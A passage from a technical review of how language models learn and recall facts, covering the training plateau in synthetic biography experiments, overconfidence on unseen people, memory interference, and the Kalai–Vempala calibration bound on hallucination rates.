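A third possibility is that the error signals reach the name only weakly. Training corrects a network by sending the error at the answer back along the connections that carried information forward. If the position before the answer attends little to the name, the parts of the network that process the name receive only a weak correction. But attention does not shift toward the name until the name tokens carry something useful, so the attention and the processing of the name each depend on the other to improve.

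All three explanations predict that the plateau grows with the number of people. With twice as many people, each person appears half as often. This halves the growth rate of the subject weights near the saddle point, doubles the training time needed for each person to appear a given number of times, and weakens any error signal specific to one person. The near-linear growth is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the explanations.

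### Is there too little information in the data?

The simplest form of the repetition explanation cannot be right, because there is evidence very early in the data that answers belong to individuals. If 64,000 people are equally likely to appear, the first repeat comes after about 320 biographies on average. If both of that person's biographies name the same city out of 800, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone who kept careful records would notice the pattern after a few such repeats, long before the end of the plateau.

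A model trained by gradient descent keeps no such records. It changes its weights slightly after each batch, and the trace of one biography may fade before the same person appears again. This makes the repetition explanation more plausible, but as an account of a weakness in the learning process rather than a shortage of information.

Attention patching also counts against the simple version. The plateau disappears even though the new model is trained on each person no more often than before, so the facts themselves do not require that many repetitions. However, the copied attention patterns come from a model that had already learned that names matter, which is what repetition is supposed to teach. The experiment shows that much of this learning concerns where to attend, but not how many repetitions a model needs to learn it without copied patterns.

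A solvable model in *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence. Its input is a sequence of T random vectors with d components each, and the correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. The model must learn both to attend to the last vector and to apply the right matrix.

Two numbers describe its progress. One is w, which measures how far the model's own matrix has moved toward the correct one. The other is Δ, the extra attention score of the last vector. Both start at zero, and near the start of training they approximately follow

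dw/dt = (1 + Δ)/τ

dΔ/dt = w/τ

with τ = T√d. The solution is w = sinh(t/τ) and Δ = cosh(t/τ) − 1. At time t = τ/10, w is about 0.1 but Δ is only 0.005. The matrix has to improve a little before attention gets any signal, and better attention then speeds up the matrix. This is the same mutual wait as between the name tokens and the attention they receive, and it makes the plateau longer for longer sequences and for vectors with more components.

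As in the toy attention model, these equations average over all possible data, so their plateau comes from the learning process alone, not from missing information. The plateau in the biography experiment could still have a different cause.

In the analysis, the saddle point and the weak error signal are also parts of a single explanation. The loss is nearly flat at the start because attention and the matrix each depend on the other to improve. Evidence for either the saddle point or the weak error signal is therefore often evidence for the other, and the experiments with biographies give little reason to treat them as competing explanations.

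### Why repetition can help without adding information

If a plateau can occur without any lack of information, it may seem odd that repetition shortens it. In the solvable model it does so by strengthening the learning signal. Suppose that the last vector is the same special vector in a fraction p of the examples and random in the rest. Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau is then proportional to

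T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.5, the plateau is about a quarter as long as it is without repetition. The model quickly learns how to handle the special vector, which pushes attention toward the last position. Once attention is there, the model also learns faster about all the other vectors. The plateau is shorter even when the test data contain no repetition.

The same tendency appeared in ordinary transformers on a different task, where the model has to find a token in the text and output the token paired with it. Models learned to do this up to twice as fast when some tokens appeared more often across the training examples, and up to four times as fast when the relevant pair was repeated within the same text. But too much repetition led to strategies that failed on new data.

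*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising result on one task, finding which 6 of 20 binary inputs determine the output. A small network learned this in 1,500 steps from about 16,000 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps when it trained on all of the roughly one million possible inputs. Each step used the whole dataset, so the difference can't come from noisy batches or from seeing each example more often.

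They attribute the speedup to chance imbalances in the small dataset, which make the second layer grow faster and so speed up the first. A small dataset with random labels, which contain no information about the task, produced a similar speedup. Better starting weights or separate learning rates for each layer removed much of the small dataset's advantage.

None of these tasks involves recalling facts about people, so repetition may work differently in the biography experiment. Still, their results weaken the argument that if repeating some people shortens the plateau, the model must have been short of information about them. A more direct test would be to measure how much of the error signal reaches the name tokens during the plateau.

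### A skewed population shortens the plateau

In real text, some people appear far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this with a power law, in which the i-th most common person appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−α). When α is 0, everyone appears equally often, and larger values concentrate the data on fewer people. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8.

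The table shows what such distributions look like for 64,000 people.

| Exponent | Share of biographies about the most common person | Share about the most common tenth | Frequency of the rarest person, compared with an even distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.1% | 49% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 8.6% | 80% | 0.09 |

At an exponent of 0.7, the 6,400 most common people account for about half of the biographies. On average, each of them appears as often as someone in an evenly distributed population of about 13,000. Since smaller populations have shorter plateaus, the model can learn to look up names relatively early from these people's biographies. It can then use the same attention patterns for everyone else.

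The drawback of skew is that rare people appear less often. The rarest person still gets about a third of an even share at an exponent of 0.7, but only a twelfth at an exponent of 1. With too much skew, the model overfits to the people who appear most often. A moderate exponent works best because common people must appear often enough for the model to learn how to recall facts, and rare people often enough for it to learn the facts about them.

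Making a group of "celebrities" appear more often than the rest can also increase how much the model knows by the end of training, so the exact shape of the distribution is not essential. In a conference talk, Zucchet and colleagues suggested that large language models may learn factual recall faster because internet data is skewed. This is plausible, but it extends a result about invented people to text that differs from the biographies in many other ways.

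### Warming up on a smaller group

If the training distribution stays skewed after the plateau ends, the model still sees too little of the rare people, even though the extra repetition of common people is no longer needed. A warm-up avoids this by training the model first on a subset of the people, which gives it a short plateau, and then on everyone.

With 128,000 people, a model trained with the warm-up reached an accuracy of 94.92%, which amounts to learning the facts of about 121,000 people. For comparison, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 83,000 people alone. It learned nearly everything about them, amounting to the facts of about 81,000 people, or the equivalent of 63.26% accuracy on the larger population. The 83,000 make up only 64.8% of that population, so a model that never sees the others can hardly score above 64.8%.

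The warm-up results fit the view that the model spends the plateau mainly learning how to recall facts. If it learned only individual facts during the warm-up, it would have no advantage with people it had not yet been trained on. But the results do not distinguish between the possible causes of the plateau, because training on fewer people strengthens the signal for each person, brings repetitions closer together and makes attending to the name useful earlier.

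Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested a related idea on a larger scale in *What Should Data Teach?* (2026). They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of general text. For the first 1.2 billion tokens, they selected examples that help the model learn to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. They used the ordinary sampling schedule for the rest of training, and the total data were the same as in a normal run.

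The model with the selected start reached the normal run's final validation performance after 82 billion tokens and was still ahead at the end. This shows that briefly changing the order of the data can have a lasting benefit. However, the attention circuit retrieves information from the model's context, while the biography task requires facts stored in the model's weights.

In a separate experiment with a 350-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that training the circuit early improved the later learning of facts, which is closer to the warm-up result. In a smaller test that changed only the order of the examples, predictions improved on mathematics and code but not on web text. The models could use facts about web topics when given the relevant passage, which suggests that they had learned where to look but still had many facts to store.

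### Position before fact in a smaller synthetic setting

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) also found, in *Facts in Stats*, that a model learns the form of an answer before its content. Their data barely resemble language. They used 100 facts, each a pair of tokens called the source and the target, and inserted each pair into 50-token sequences of filler generated by a random rule. The sequences follow ten templates, which differ in the filler rule, the positions of the two fact tokens, or both. A small four-layer transformer reads the first half of a sequence, which contains the source, and has to complete the second half.

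A good completion has the correct target in the right place, among plausible filler. These data contain no relations, so the equivalent of an answer of the right kind is any fact token in a position reserved for one. The model learned where to put a fact token before it learned which one to put there. Longer sequences delayed the learning of positions, which delayed the learning of facts, often by more. A more complicated rule for the filler could also slow the learning of facts, even though the facts stayed the same.

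These experiments mainly tested how many templates each fact should appear in. Using more templates made the model slower to recall facts in familiar templates. But when a fact appeared in only one or two of the ten templates, the model often failed to recall it in a new template, and in most settings longer training did not help. With a budget of about 3,000 steps, an intermediate number of templates was best. By 16,000 steps, the models with the most varied data had overtaken the others. The biographies, with 20 training templates per attribute, are at the varied end of this range.

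Behnia and colleagues then used attention patching and related methods to find which parts of the model caused the failures. They copied trained parts from a model that had seen each fact in nine templates into a new model that saw each fact in only one. The table shows how well the new model completed facts in unfamiliar templates after 10,000 steps. The unembedding is the layer that converts the model's internal state into scores for the possible next tokens.

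| Parts taken from the trained model | Position accuracy | Correct fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 48% |
| Unembedding | 59% | 60% |
| Attention patterns | 97% | 32% |
| Token embeddings | 99% | 5% |
| Attention patterns and unembedding | 99% | 83% |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 99% | 89% |
| All three | 100% | 96% |

With the trained token embeddings alone, the model almost always puts a fact token in the right place, but the token is correct only 5% of the time. This resembles a population guess, which would be correct about 1% of the time with 100 equally common targets. With the trained attention patterns, the model also gets the position right but not the fact. In the biography experiment, by contrast, supplying attention patterns was enough for the model to start learning individual facts right away.

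The two results are consistent because they concern different problems. The biography model is trained on many wordings of every attribute, and its only problem is a slow start. The model in the table has trouble separating each fact from the surrounding text because it is trained on a single template per fact, and better attention can't make up for that lack of variety.

Another experiment by Behnia and colleagues is more relevant to the speed of learning. When they gave the new model a trained unembedding (the output layer) and kept it fixed, facts no longer took longer to learn as the number of templates increased. In this setting, then, the output layer causes the delay that comes with varied data. Part of the benefit may come from copying the layer from a model that already knew all 100 facts. Still, the result suggests that attention may not be the only part of a language model that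 can slow the learning of facts.

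## How confident the model is, and what it says about people it has never seen

Nichani and colleagues call the plateau the hallucination stage, while Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" only for the overconfident predictions that begin after it. Under the broader definition, we can find hallucinations by counting wrong answers of the right type, such as a wrong city given as a birthplace. A plateau model that guesses among 800 equally common birthplaces is wrong 799 times out of 800. Under the narrower definition, we have to compare the model's confidence with the population statistics.

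### Why a model on the plateau is calibrated

A guess based on population statistics is calibrated both for people in the training data and for people the model has never seen. On the plateau, the model gives each of the 800 birthplaces a probability of about 1/800, and each is correct for about one person in 800 in either group. The loss is therefore at the no-knowledge baseline for both groups.

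The program that invents the people assigns their attributes at random, so a new name contains no information about the person's birthplace. Any departure from the population statistics therefore raises a model's expected loss on people it has never seen. A model can get below the baseline only on the people in its training data, by learning about them.

The increase in loss depends on how confident the model is. Suppose it puts probability c on one city for each stranger and divides the rest evenly among the other 799. Whatever the value of c, the chosen city is correct for only one stranger in 800, so the loss is higher than the baseline by about −ln(1 − c). This is 0.7 for a confidence of 50%, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

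### The test on 16,000 held-out people

Throughout training, Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who never appeared in the training data. They measured the loss on the answers, the accuracy, the average probability of the most likely token and the average entropy of the predictions.

Shortly after the plateau, the loss on held-out people rose above the no-knowledge baseline, while the loss on training people fell below it. The model's most likely token had a lower average probability for held-out people than for training people, and its predictions had higher entropy. So the model was less confident about held-out people than about training people, but more confident than the population statistics justified.

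The averages probably understate the difference between the groups because they cover all the tokens in an answer. Once the model has the first part of a city's name, the rest is often easy to predict, even for a person it has never seen. The experiment appears to rest on a single training run, although repeated runs of the main experiment varied little.

The overconfidence causes problems in later training. When Zucchet and colleagues trained the finished model on new people, it needed many steps to correct its wrong predictions about them, and it lost much of its earlier knowledge in the process.

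Training doesn't correct the overconfidence sooner because it soon runs out of people the model hasn't seen. Each step uses 128 biographies, so each of the 64,000 people appears about once every 500 steps, and by step 2,500 more than 99% of them have appeared at least once. From then on, nearly every example is about someone the model has already seen, and that person's answers never change. More confident predictions about these people reduce the loss, and almost no example penalizes a confident prediction about someone new. Ordinary text keeps introducing new names and should discourage such predictions more, but the biography experiment can't show by how much.

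### How stored answers can leak into a guess

Zucchet and colleagues call their study of hallucinations preliminary and offer only a hypothesis about the cause of the confidence gap. If the network's memory works like a linear key-value database with names as its keys, a new name may be hard to distinguish from stored ones.

Nichani and colleagues analyze a memory of this kind. Each name and each answer has a vector, and the memory is a single matrix, the sum over all stored facts of the answer vector times the name vector. If the answer vectors are at right angles to one another, the score of answer a for a given name is

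score(a) = g · Σ overlap(name, stored name)

where the sum runs over the stored people whose answer is a. The overlap is 1 for identical names and 0 for names whose vectors are at right angles. The factor g, added here to represent training, is the strength with which the memory stores its facts.

Suppose the memory holds two people. James Frida Zhu was born in Shanghai and has the name vector (1, 0). Maria Omar Costa was born in Lima and has the name vector (0, 1). A stranger called James Omar Zhu shares two names with the first and one with the second. His name vector is (0.8, 0.6), so it overlaps with James Frida Zhu's by 0.8 and with Maria Omar Costa's by 0.6.

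If there are ten equally common birthplaces and g is 5, the stranger's score is 4 for Shanghai, 3 for Lima and 0 for each of the other eight cities. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 20.1 and eight ones, then divides each result by their sum. Shanghai gets a probability of 66% and Lima 24%, although the memory contains nothing about the stranger.

The table shows what happens as the model stores the facts more strongly. The stranger's loss is an average over the ten cities where he might have been born.

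| Strength g | Stored person: correct city | Stored person: loss | Stranger: Shanghai | Stranger: Lima | Stranger: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.30 | 10% | 10% | 2.30 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.80 | 30% | 20% | 2.51 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.06 | 66% | 24% | 3.72 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 88% | 12% | 6.73 |

The same change that reduces the loss on the stored people increases it on the stranger. The softmax amplifies the leak, because doubling g squares the ratio between the probabilities of Shanghai and Lima. The stranger's top probability is lower than the stored people's at every strength above zero. This pattern matches the experiment with held-out people, though other mechanisms could also produce it.

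First and middle names in the biographies come from a list of 900, and last names come from a list of 1,000. If the held-out names come from the same lists, a typical held-out person would share a last name with about 64 of the 64,000 people in the training data. About one held-out person in five would share two of their three names, in the same positions, with someone in the training data.

The hypothesis also predicts that storing more people in a network of the same size would crowd the names together, which would narrow the confidence gap and make hallucinations worse. Zucchet and colleagues leave a proper test to future work, but they mention that gradually increasing the population had no significant effect on their measurements.

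Testing facts a model already knows gives better evidence that overlap matters. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a language model the countries of 10,000 invented places and then checked what it still knew about real ones. Some of the invented names combined pieces of real city names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, and two other sets were in between.

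The model forgot more when its internal representations of the new names were more like those of real cities. Accuracy on the real places fell by 2.1 percentage points with random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 with the mixed names, and 10.3 with the city-like names. In a linear memory, learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the two names. The same equation applies to the name of a person the model has never seen, but Kaplan and colleagues measured damage to stored facts, not confidence about unknown places. They call their account qualitative because it predicts which names do more harm but not exactly how much.

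In the linear example, any answer leaked through interference belongs to a stored person. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes a different kind of memory, in which stored patterns can combine into a new one that matches none of them, and compares this to hallucination.

### When predictions drift toward the average answer

The linear memory can also do the opposite and make a population guess for a name it hasn't stored. This happens when the name's vector is at right angles to both stored name vectors, because every city then has a score of 0 and a probability of 10%, no matter how large g is.

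Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar tendency in neural networks, most of them image classifiers. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved toward the single prediction that would minimize training loss if the network had to give it for every input. With cross-entropy loss, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data, which corresponds to the population statistics here.

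The experiments covered eight datasets, including photographs, sketches, medical images and product reviews, with three loss functions. A separate classifier was trained to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, and its score measured how unfamiliar the test inputs were. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it was always right. Predictions were generally closer to the best constant answer when the score was higher.

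The researchers' explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly only to the few directions that matter for its training data. An unfamiliar input mostly falls outside these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, leaving the contribution of the bias terms, which is the same for every input. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant answer.

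This doesn't contradict the biography experiment, because the held-out people differ little from the training people by this measure. Their names come from the same kinds of lists, and their biographies have the same form. A classifier that had not memorized the training names would have little information for telling the two groups apart, so the score would probably be near 0.5. The network responds to a held-out name much as it responds to a training name. This helps in image recognition, where a new photograph of a car has a lot in common with earlier ones, but it harms factual recall, because people with similar names need not share a birthplace.

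The model's lower confidence about held-out people may be a partial shift toward the population statistics, since its predictions for them are sharper than those statistics but flatter than its predictions for training people. For a name that has no overlap with the training names, the model should guess from the population statistics, provided that the network's biases encode them. Zucchet and colleagues did not report a test with increasingly unfamiliar names, which would show whether the predictions eventually reach the population statistics.

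The drift also fails if an unfamiliar input produces a strong signal. Kang and colleagues found this with images altered to fool a network, and with a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions toward the average, but adding noisy pixels moved the predictions away from it, toward higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The drift therefore depends on how strongly an input activates the features the network has learned, and an input can activate them strongly without resembling the training data in any useful way.

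After a language model is trained further, this average can be that of a small part of the data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They classed a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct answer a low probability before fine-tuning.

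One version of the model was fine-tuned on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For another version, the answers to familiar questions were spread the same way, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. The second model had thus learned to guess from the statistics of the unfamiliar questions rather than those of all its fine-tuning data.

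This requires training examples that the model cannot easily answer from what it has stored. Early in training, the biography model has many of these, and it guesses from population statistics. Later, it has learned most of the people in its training data, so few such examples remain.

### Can the model tell a guess from a stored fact?

The confidence gap in the biography experiment is a difference between group averages. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can be detected "to some extent". A single answer may still be hard to classify, because a model stores some facts more strongly than others.

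Suppose the fact about Shanghai has a strength of 5 in the two-person memory and the fact about Lima has a strength of 2. The model then assigns a probability of 45% to Maria Omar Costa's true birthplace, and 83% to Shanghai as the birthplace of James Omar Zhu, whom it has never seen. A rule that accepts answers above 50% would accept the false answer about Zhu and reject the true one about Costa.

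A model could also learn a separate signal for truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues studied how this might happen in a small attention model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Each training example contains two subjects, both followed by an answer. In a fraction ρ of the examples both answers are correct, and in the rest both are random. If the first answer is wrong, the second is almost certainly wrong too, so a model that recognizes the error can avoid a confident mistake on the second.

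With ρ = 0.99 and 512 subjects, the model learned the facts within about 1,000 batches. It still gave the memorized answer a probability near 1 at that point, even after a false first statement. A linear classifier could not separate true from false examples by the model's internal state until about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model became less confident after a false statement.

The delay is plausible given how little the model gains from the signal. With many possible answers, knowing whether an example is true reduces the loss on the second answer by

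−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.99 this is only 0.056, compared with ln 512 ≈ 6.24 for a model that goes from uniform guessing to certainty about an answer.

In a simplified version with fixed embeddings, the signal comes from comparing the stated answer with the stored one. The model adds up what it has learned about the subject and about the stated answer. These contributions largely cancel when the stated answer matches the stored one, so the combined vector is shorter than when they differ. Layer normalization then rescales the vector to a fixed length. After a true statement, the vector contains less irrelevant material, so rescaling amplifies the prediction for the second subject and makes it more confident.

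A short vector had the opposite effect in the image networks, where it led to flatter predictions because the useful signal itself shrank and the biases dominated. In the truth model, the part that shrinks is left over from the first statement, so the signal about the second subject becomes a larger share of the total.

This model separates true from false statements about subjects it has learned, which is not quite the same as separating learned subjects from unseen ones. If the weights for an unseen subject are still zero, the model has no stored answer to match or contradict the stated one. In the simplest symmetric case, the squared length of the combined contribution is then exactly halfway between its values for a true and a false statement. The signal might therefore be intermediate for unseen subjects, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this.

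The biography model probably has no such signal, because its training data contain no false statements. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained their full attention model only on true examples, the linear separation did not emerge. It emerged when 99.9% of the examples were true, so a few false ones can be enough. Real text contains clusters of falsehoods. In news articles they analyzed, two event descriptions from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as chance would predict.

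Larger models represent whether a name is familiar. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (*Toward a Gricean Retreat*, 2026) replaced real names in factual sentences with invented ones and trained linear classifiers on the internal states of Pythia models. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, the classifiers ranked a random real name above a random invented one more than 90% of the time.

Part of this may reflect the form of the names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) addresses this by comparing famous people and places with both obscure real ones and invented ones. Among its athletes, token count alone distinguished the famous name from the invented one in 61% or 68% of pairs, depending on the tokenizer. That is well below 90%, so name length alone is unlikely to explain the Pythia result, though the two studies use different names.

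Even so, the Pythia models did not use the signal to avoid guessing. Srinivas and colleagues found that, for both real and invented names, the models strongly preferred a specific answer, such as a named city, to a vague but correct one like "his hometown".

Fine-tuning can make a model's answer depend on how familiar the question is. In a second experiment with Llama 2, on trivia questions, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions with "I don't know". The model then gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was fine-tuned on the same number of "I don't know" replies, assigned to questions at random, and its tendency to give that reply did not depend on familiarity.

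## Why calibrated models must err on facts missing from their training data

A model that has learned everything in its training data still has no information about facts missing from that data. Kalai and Vempala asked how often such a model must write falsehoods. Their answer applies to every architecture and learning algorithm, because they treat a trained model only as a probability distribution over texts.

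One of their examples is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. Ordinary text is full of such details, so a model that predicts text well must assign probability to sentences like this one. When the same model generates text, it produces similar sentences about other people, lunches and days. Almost all of them are false, because the model has no information about who ate what and where.

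### The premises

The theorem concerns text that a model writes without a prompt. It has four main premises:

- The training documents are independent random draws from a source that never changes. Each document states at most one fact, and none contains an error.
- The facts are arbitrary, which means that no pattern connects them. The facts in the training data give no hint about the others.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
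- Given the training data, every statement outside it is equally likely to be true, and none is expected to occur more often than another.

The first premise deliberately favors the model by assuming perfect training data. Real data contain errors and go out of date, but those defects can't explain mistakes that a model makes even with perfect data. Other simplifications could make the problem look worse than it is. Kalai and Vempala concede, for instance, that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts each.

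The second premise excludes anything a model could work out from a rule. For example, a person can tell that 572 < 120,523 without having seen it in print. There is no statistical reason for a model to get such systematic facts wrong, and the theorem does not apply to them or to the lunches of someone who eats the same thing every day.

The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy, and even the lunch example violates it. If the training data include the fact that Wilkins had tuna at Salumeria, she did not have soup somewhere else at the same meal, so some unseen statements are less likely than others. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version in which an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely as the average one. This makes the error term r times as large, and if people's lunches are predictable, r becomes so large that the bound is useless.

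A statement counts as a fact here if the source could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. In an example from Das and Srivastava (2026, *Innovation*), a model trained on text drawn from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something Wikipedia doesn't contain. A true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, and an error in Wikipedia as a fact.

### Calibration as averaging

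Kalai and Vempala's calibration compares how often a model writes a statement with how often that statement appears in the source, whereas a weather forecaster's compares predicted probabilities with how often the events happen. A calibrated model should therefore state Einstein's birthday far more often than a stranger's, even though both statements are true.

The formal definition starts by sorting all statements into groups. Within each group B, it replaces the true frequencies with their average. The model, whose distribution is g, is calibrated to the source distribution p if some grouping gives

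g(y) = p(B) / |B|

for every statement y in every group B, where |B| is the number of statements in the group. In other words, among the statements that the model rates alike, the average true frequency equals the model's probability.

The table shows a source with six possible statements, of which only A and B appear in the training data.

| Statement | True | In the training data | Frequency in the source | Calibrated model | Reciting model |
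|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| B | yes | yes | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| C | yes | no | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| D | yes | no | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| E | no | no | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| F | no | no | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The calibrated model treats A and B as one group and the four unseen statements as another. It gives the unseen statements 40% in total, which is the missing mass. Half of this goes to the two falsehoods, E and F, so 20% of what the model writes is false. If there were 1,000 falsehoods instead of two, nearly all of the 40% would go to them.

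A model that matched the source exactly would never err, and it would also be calibrated, with every statement in a group of its own. But building it would require knowing that C and D are true and that E and F are false. So calibration causes errors only when the training data give no way to tell unseen facts from falsehoods.

A model's miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the group averages. This is how much probability would have to move to calibrate the model while keeping its present groups.

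A model can avoid all errors by reciting its training data, as the reciting model in the table does, but that model's miscalibration is (20 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10)/2 = 40%, as large as the missing mass. A model that always declines to state a fact also makes no errors, but it too is badly calibrated unless the source rarely states facts. The theorem allows for both models, but neither predicts text well.

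A model rarely gives two statements exactly the same probability. Kalai and Vempala therefore also define miscalibration using a fixed number of groups of statements, each covering a range of probabilities and about an equal share of the model's output.

The argument relies on the calibration of whole statements because the calibration of single tokens is a poor measure of how a model handles facts. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated at the token level but write mostly gibberish. However, a fact can be worded in so many ways that the calibration of whole statements can't be computed for many models.

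### The bound and its proof

The theorem gives a lower limit on the hallucination rate, the probability that a text written by the model contains a falsehood:

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − a small term

The missing mass isn't directly observable, but the share of training statements about facts seen once is a good estimate of it. With this estimate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% in the form

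hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Suppose the monofact rate is 20%, there are 10,000 falsehoods for every fact, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With 10,000 documents, the last two terms are 3% and 7%, so at least 10% of the model's texts contain a falsehood. With a million documents and the same monofact rate, the minimum is 16.3%.

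The proof has three steps.

1. Every false statement is unseen, because the training data contain no errors. The hallucination rate is therefore the probability that the model gives to all unseen statements, minus the part that goes to unseen facts.
2. A calibrated model gives the unseen statements about as much probability as the source does, which is the missing mass. Averaging within a group that contains both kinds can shift some probability from unseen to seen statements. But unseen statements are far more numerous, so the expected shift is tiny. Miscalibration can lower the total further, by no more than its own size.
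3. Very little of this probability goes to unseen facts. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the model can't do better than chance however it spreads its probability. On average, the share that goes to facts is at most the number of facts divided by the number of unseen statements.

The shift in step 2 and the share in step 3 are both small on average, but either could be large in an unlucky case. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns these averages into a 99% guarantee and introduces the factor of 300.

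Kalai and Vempala also show that no general lower bound could be much higher. They construct a learner that satisfies every condition of the theorem, though it would be a very poor language model. It memorizes every fact in its data, spreads a total probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over all unseen statements, and spreads the rest evenly over the facts it has seen. It hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate, and its miscalibration shrinks toward zero as the data grow.

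The bound also applies to each type of fact separately, so a model may have to invent many claims about what people ate for lunch but hardly any about capital cities.

### Estimating how much is missing

The Good–Turing estimate measures how much a dataset is missing by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and the idea goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 statements of fact, and 2,000 of them are about facts that appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact no longer appears in the data. Because the statements are independent draws from the same source, we can treat the removed one as a new statement. About 20% of new statements should therefore be about facts missing from the data.

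The method works without any assumption about how common each fact is. Kalai and colleagues state a guarantee which implies that, with 95% probability, the estimate from 10,000 statements is within about 5 percentage points of the true missing mass. For a million statements, the margin is about half a point.

For example, a hypothetical source might have 1,000 common facts, which account for 80% of all statements, and a million rare facts, which share the other 20% equally. The table gives expected values for three sizes of training set.

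| Training statements | Facts seen once | Share of statements | Rare facts never seen | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 998,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 164,000 | 16.4% | 819,000 | 16.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 271,000 | 2.7% | 135,000 | 2.7% |

The estimate matches the missing mass in every row. A hundred times as much data reduces the missing mass only from 20% to 16.4%, because most of the rare facts are still absent. The missing mass falls sharply only when there is enough data for a typical rare fact to appear about twice.

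Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once even in a dataset the size of the web, because developers remove duplicates and because sources such as the notes of public meetings contain details nobody repeats. In many collections that follow a power law, the share of items that appear once also stays about constant as the collection grows. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies the bound to scientific discovery.

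### The facts seen once are not the predicted errors

The theorem uses the facts a model has seen once only to estimate how much the model has never seen. This doesn't imply that the model gets those facts wrong, though the theorem is easy to misread that way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* encourages the misreading by inferring that if 20% of birthdays are seen once, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

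In the first row of the table, the 2,000 facts seen once account for 0.04% of future statements. Even if the model got all of them wrong, those errors would contribute almost nothing to a 20% hallucination rate. Nearly all the missing mass belongs to the 998,000 rare facts that never appear in the data.

Kalai and Vempala's own learner shows the same thing, since it remembers a fact perfectly after a single appearance and errs only when it makes up statements about things it has never seen. Real models may well fail to learn a fact from one mention, but the theorem neither assumes nor predicts that failure of learning. Experiments with trained models are needed to measure how common it is.

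Invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Lawyers have been fined $5,000 for filing a document that cited court cases a model had made up. But the theorem gives no reason why a model has to invent references. Published articles and books usually appear many times in training data, such as on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other reference lists, so their missing mass should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of the invented references.

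### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues later derived a similar bound from a more general result about classification. They argue that a model can reliably write valid statements only if its probabilities separate valid statements from errors.

They define a test in which a classifier has to decide whether a statement is valid. Half the test statements come from the source, which contains only valid ones. The other half are errors, chosen uniformly from all plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier by accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is then

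error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and the calibration error δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total frequency in the source.

The factor of 2 appears because each error the classifier accepts counts at least twice as much in the model's error rate as in the classifier's. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|.

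The other kind of mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 30% of the source, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its probability to statements it rejects. Hardly any of that probability can go to valid statements, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. So nearly 30% must go to errors, again about twice the misclassification rate.

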